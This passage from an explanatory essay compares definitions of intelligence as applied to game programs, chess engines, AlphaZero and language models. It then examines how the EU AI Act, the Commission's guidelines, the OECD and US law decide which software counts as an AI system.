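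Dhar and colleagues also want to know whether a model fails on hard tasks or at random. They plot its success against task difficulty, calculate how widely the successes spread, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread. The formula as they write it has a serious flaw, because it can give a weaker program a higher score. If one program solves every task up to a difficulty of 1 and nothing harder, and another does the same up to a difficulty of 10, the spreads are about 0.29 and 9.1. The weaker program then gets a generality of 3.5 and the stronger one 0.11. The formula could at best compare programs that solve about the same number of tasks. The simple average and the advice to look at where a model fails are the safer parts of the proposal.

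Even a perfect measure of generality wouldn't satisfy Block or Maudlin, who care about how a system produces its answers. Dhar and colleagues would probably accept that, since they aim to measure which systems are useful. They recommend setting aside the question of whether a system, such as a language model, is *really* intelligent.

### The verdicts side by side

| Definition | Pac-Man ghost | Minimax chess program | AlphaZero | Language model | What decides it |
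|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: seeming human in conversation | Can't take the test | Can't take the test | Can't take the test | Passed in 2025 with a persona | Humanlike conversation |
| Minsky: tasks that need intelligence in people | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Yes | The task |
| McCarthy, Russell and Norvig: achieving goals | Slightly | Yes, at chess | Yes, at its games | Yes, at many tasks | The choice of goal |
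| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments | Close to zero | Close to zero | Close to zero | Much higher, though nobody can calculate it | Generality |
| Chollet: learning new skills efficiently | No | No | Learns, but very inefficiently | Yes in actions, doubtful in prior experience | Learning in use |
| Wang: adapting with limited knowledge and resources | No | No | Only in training | Partly, through its context and files | Learning in use |
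| Dhar and colleagues: average across tasks | Close to zero | Close to zero | Low | High | Generality |

Apart from Turing's game, the definitions that separate the programs depend on how general a program is and whether it learns while in use. A program can have one without the other. A ghost that learned each player's favourite routes would begin to pass Wang's test but still be useless outside its maze. A language model that lost its context after every message could still answer questions on thousands of subjects, but it couldn't work out the rules of a new game.

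The ghost and the minimax program are not general and do not learn during use, so they can count as intelligent only under a definition that looks at single tasks or goals. AlphaZero's training method can learn several games, but each trained network plays only one and no longer learns. A language model is clearly general, but people who require learning during use disagree about whether it qualifies, because some count notes and context as learning and others count only changes to the parameters.

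## Where the law draws the line

Researchers can leave open whether intelligence requires learning during use, but lawmakers have to decide which programs their rules cover. The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to "AI systems", so a company that sells software in Europe needs to know whether its product counts as one. A company that breaks the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law blog Data Protection Report.

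### Seven elements

The Act defines an AI system in one long sentence, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide into seven elements. The guidelines don't discuss video games, but we can apply the elements to the behaviour tree that controls a marine in Halo 2:

| Element of the definition | Halo 2's behaviour tree |
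|---|---|
| It is machine-based | Yes, it is software on a games console |
| It operates with some degree of autonomy | Yes, nobody steers the marine |
| It may adapt after release | It doesn't, but this element is optional |
| It has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes, such as fighting or joining the player's vehicle |
| It infers, from its input, how to generate outputs | No, Bungie wrote the behaviours and their order |
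| Its outputs include predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes, it decides what the marine does next |
| Its outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment | Yes, they change the battle in the game |

Only the word "infers" excludes the behaviour tree, and most ordinary software, from the legal definition. The law firm Linklaters' *EU* points out that Microsoft Word also runs without intervention from Microsoft, so autonomy in this sense excludes very little. The Commission calls the capability to infer the indispensable condition that separates AI systems from other software.

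Whether a program meets the definition depends on how it came to produce its outputs. The program doesn't have to be general, since the Commission's examples include a spam filter, and it doesn't have to learn during use.

### What counts as inferring

In one sense, a calculator infers 95 from 36 + 59, so "infer" needs a narrower meaning in the Act. The Commission takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to the time when developers build the system. Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, lists two kinds of technique that allow a system to infer: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from facts and rules that people have encoded. The recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

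In *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues emphasize that whether software counts as an AI system depends on how it produces its results. Software that a government uses to decide asylum cases is an AI system if it learned its method from data, but not if it applies rules that officials wrote, even though its decisions matter just as much to the asylum seekers. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, isn't an AI system either, however complicated it is.

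Language models infer in this sense. The Commission's examples of machine learning include models that "learn to predict the next token". This training is a reason to call a chatbot AI under European law, although sceptics cite it when they call chatbots mere statistics.

The Act doesn't specify how much of a program has to come from data. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, written with Tabea Naeven, proposes a scale:

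| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability |
| 2 | Which of several ready-made options to use | Automatic selection of the facts that go into a formula |
| 3 | The structure of the program's decisions | A decision tree fitted to data |
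| 4 | Also the features that describe each input | Neural networks, including language models |

On this scale, a decision tree that a designer writes for a game guard is at level 0, while one that an algorithm fits to data is at level 3, even if the two trees are identical. Poretschkin and Naeven think that level 3 and above fit the Act's idea of inference well. Level 1 is uncertain because the Commission's guidelines seem to exclude logistic regression without clearly explaining why.

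They then built two scoring systems to predict which borrowers would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment, using a dataset with 150,000 entries. Both used logistic regression. In the first system, algorithms chose the facts to use and divided each into bands, such as ranges of income. In the second, people did this by hand. The first system reaches level 3 and the second level 1, but they ranked borrowers by risk almost equally well, scoring 0.852 and 0.850 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A bank could therefore come under the Act's strict rules for credit scoring if it used the first system and perhaps avoid them if it used the second.

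### The trouble with the chess program

In paragraph 48 of the guidelines, the Commission treats a chess program that uses minimax and a heuristic evaluation function as a "classical heuristic", outside the definition, because it applies predefined rules and doesn't need to learn from data. Deep Blue fits this description. But in paragraph 39, the Commission lists expert systems and "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that do count as AI, and minimax is a search method.

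Data Protection Report describes the same conflict and suggests that the Commission may mean to exclude basic rules and include complex ones. This doesn't fit the example very well, since Deep Blue was a highly complex program, while an early expert system could be a short list of rules.

The guidelines are no clearer about expert systems. In paragraph 39, the Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but in paragraph 55 it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

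Recital 12 makes the line hard to draw because it excludes rules that people wrote but includes systems that reason from knowledge that people encoded. Hermanns and colleagues remark that every program could count as using logic to draw conclusions from symbols, so this part of the recital needs a narrow reading. They would exclude traditional rule-based systems, with the possible exception of some elaborate expert systems.

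The wording is partly a compromise. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, the first draft of the Act came with a list of AI techniques that included general statistical procedures and optimisation methods. Critics objected that the list would cover many conventional programs, so the EU's member governments replaced it with references to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The guidelines then brought back optimisation methods as an example of logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

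### The critics

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, criticised the guidelines the day after the Commission first published them in February 2025. The passages it criticised are still in the July 2025 text. ICCL argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression is exempt only when it is used to improve mathematical optimisation, so a program that uses it to decide who is eligible for public benefits would still be an AI system. ICCL also argues that the guidelines contradict the Act. The recital treats the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing, while the Commission says that some methods infer but don't go beyond it.

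ICCL also objects to the Commission's reasons for excluding methods, which include that a method has been used for many years and that a basic statistical rule could perform as well. ICCL calls the first reason bizarre, since a method's age should be irrelevant to whether it infers. Linklaters connects that reason with the idea that AI is whatever computers still can't do, so the AI effect may have influenced official guidance. The second reason could exclude a simple n-gram model, even though it learns from text and predicts the next word, as a chatbot does.

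The law firm Linklaters thinks a "bright line test" for AI is impossible. Its lawyers write that DeepMind is unlikely to deny that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, uses an AI system, and that regulators are unlikely to claim authority over the arcade game Frogger. But they see no clear point between the two at which a very complex program turns from traditional software into AI. They compare this to copyright, where courts have never fixed the boundary between an idea, which anyone may use, and an author's expression of it.

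Vague boundaries are common in law and wouldn't be a serious fault by themselves. The contradiction about search is worse, because it affects programs whose workings we know completely. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Sorting the game programs

The Commission has directly addressed only two of the programs below, so the other answers are inferences from its reasoning:

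| Program | AI system under the Act? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax chess program | No | The Commission's own example |
| Language model | Yes | The Commission's own example |
| Behaviour tree | No | Inference: people wrote all the rules |
| F.E.A.R.'s planner | Unclear, probably not | Inference: it searches, but with a long-established heuristic method |
| Samuel's draughts program | Unclear | Inference: it learned which features to use and their weights, but only from a list that Samuel wrote |
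| AlphaZero | Yes | Inference: the Commission counts reinforcement learning as an AI technique |

F.E.A.R.'s planner is the hardest to classify. It used Orkin's descriptions of actions to build plans that nobody had written, which makes it closely resemble the systems the Commission describes as reasoning by searching through encoded knowledge. But its A* search relied on a heuristic estimate, so it seems as much a classical heuristic as minimax. Hermanns and colleagues would probably exclude it too, because people defined what every action means.

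Samuel's draughts program adjusted the weights in its formula and chose which features to use from a list he had written. That puts it at level 2 on Poretschkin and Naeven's scale, a level they consider intermediate. AlphaZero and the minimax program both search, but only AlphaZero learned how to evaluate positions, so the two chess programs fall on opposite sides of the line.

### What depends on the answer

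For most programs, including a game studio's planner, it makes little difference whether the law counts them as AI. The European Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the AI Act, which concentrates on prohibited practices, high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and a few cases where people need to know that AI is involved. The Commission lists "AI-enabled video games" as an example of AI with minimal or no risk, for which the Act introduces no rules. The one general duty is for companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

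A character that runs on a language model may have to be disclosed as AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems which interact directly with people to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The exception appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A lawyer writing in Chambers' *Same NPC, different rules* concludes that the duty can cover characters that talk with players in real time. A studio could argue that the exception applies because players obviously know a shopkeeper in a game isn't a person. The duty doesn't apply to a shopkeeper with a dialogue tree, because no AI system is involved. The company that developed the language model has separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

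The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change its definition of an AI system. The new text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes the definition of a "safety component" and adds definitions for company sizes. The bigger change is that the main duties for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidance up to 20 July 2026 and includes nothing newer on the definition.

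### The OECD and American definitions

The EU took most of its wording from the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's revised definition also requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs, but it mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as qualities that vary between AI systems. The OECD's list of typical AI techniques includes both machine learning and knowledge-based approaches. The definition itself doesn't exclude rules written by people, so an expert system meets it more easily than it meets the EU's.

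American law defines artificial intelligence in several ways. One federal definition, in the U.S. Code (2024), covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people have set. A Pac-Man ghost easily meets this part of the definition, since it decides which way to turn in a virtual maze to reach a target its designers chose.

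The US definition adds that AI systems perceive their environments, automatically turn their perceptions into models, and use those models to work out options for information or action. A ghost hardly does this, since it only compares distances to a target. A minimax program arguably does, because it takes in a position, builds a tree of possible continuations and uses the tree to compare moves. The definition does not exclude programs with rules written by people. A language model also fits, although the definition leaves out "content", which the EU and the OECD both list as an output.

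A broad definition causes little trouble in this part of the code, which deals with federal AI research, education and an advisory committee. A chess program that met the definition wouldn't have to undergo the checks that the EU requires for high-risk AI.
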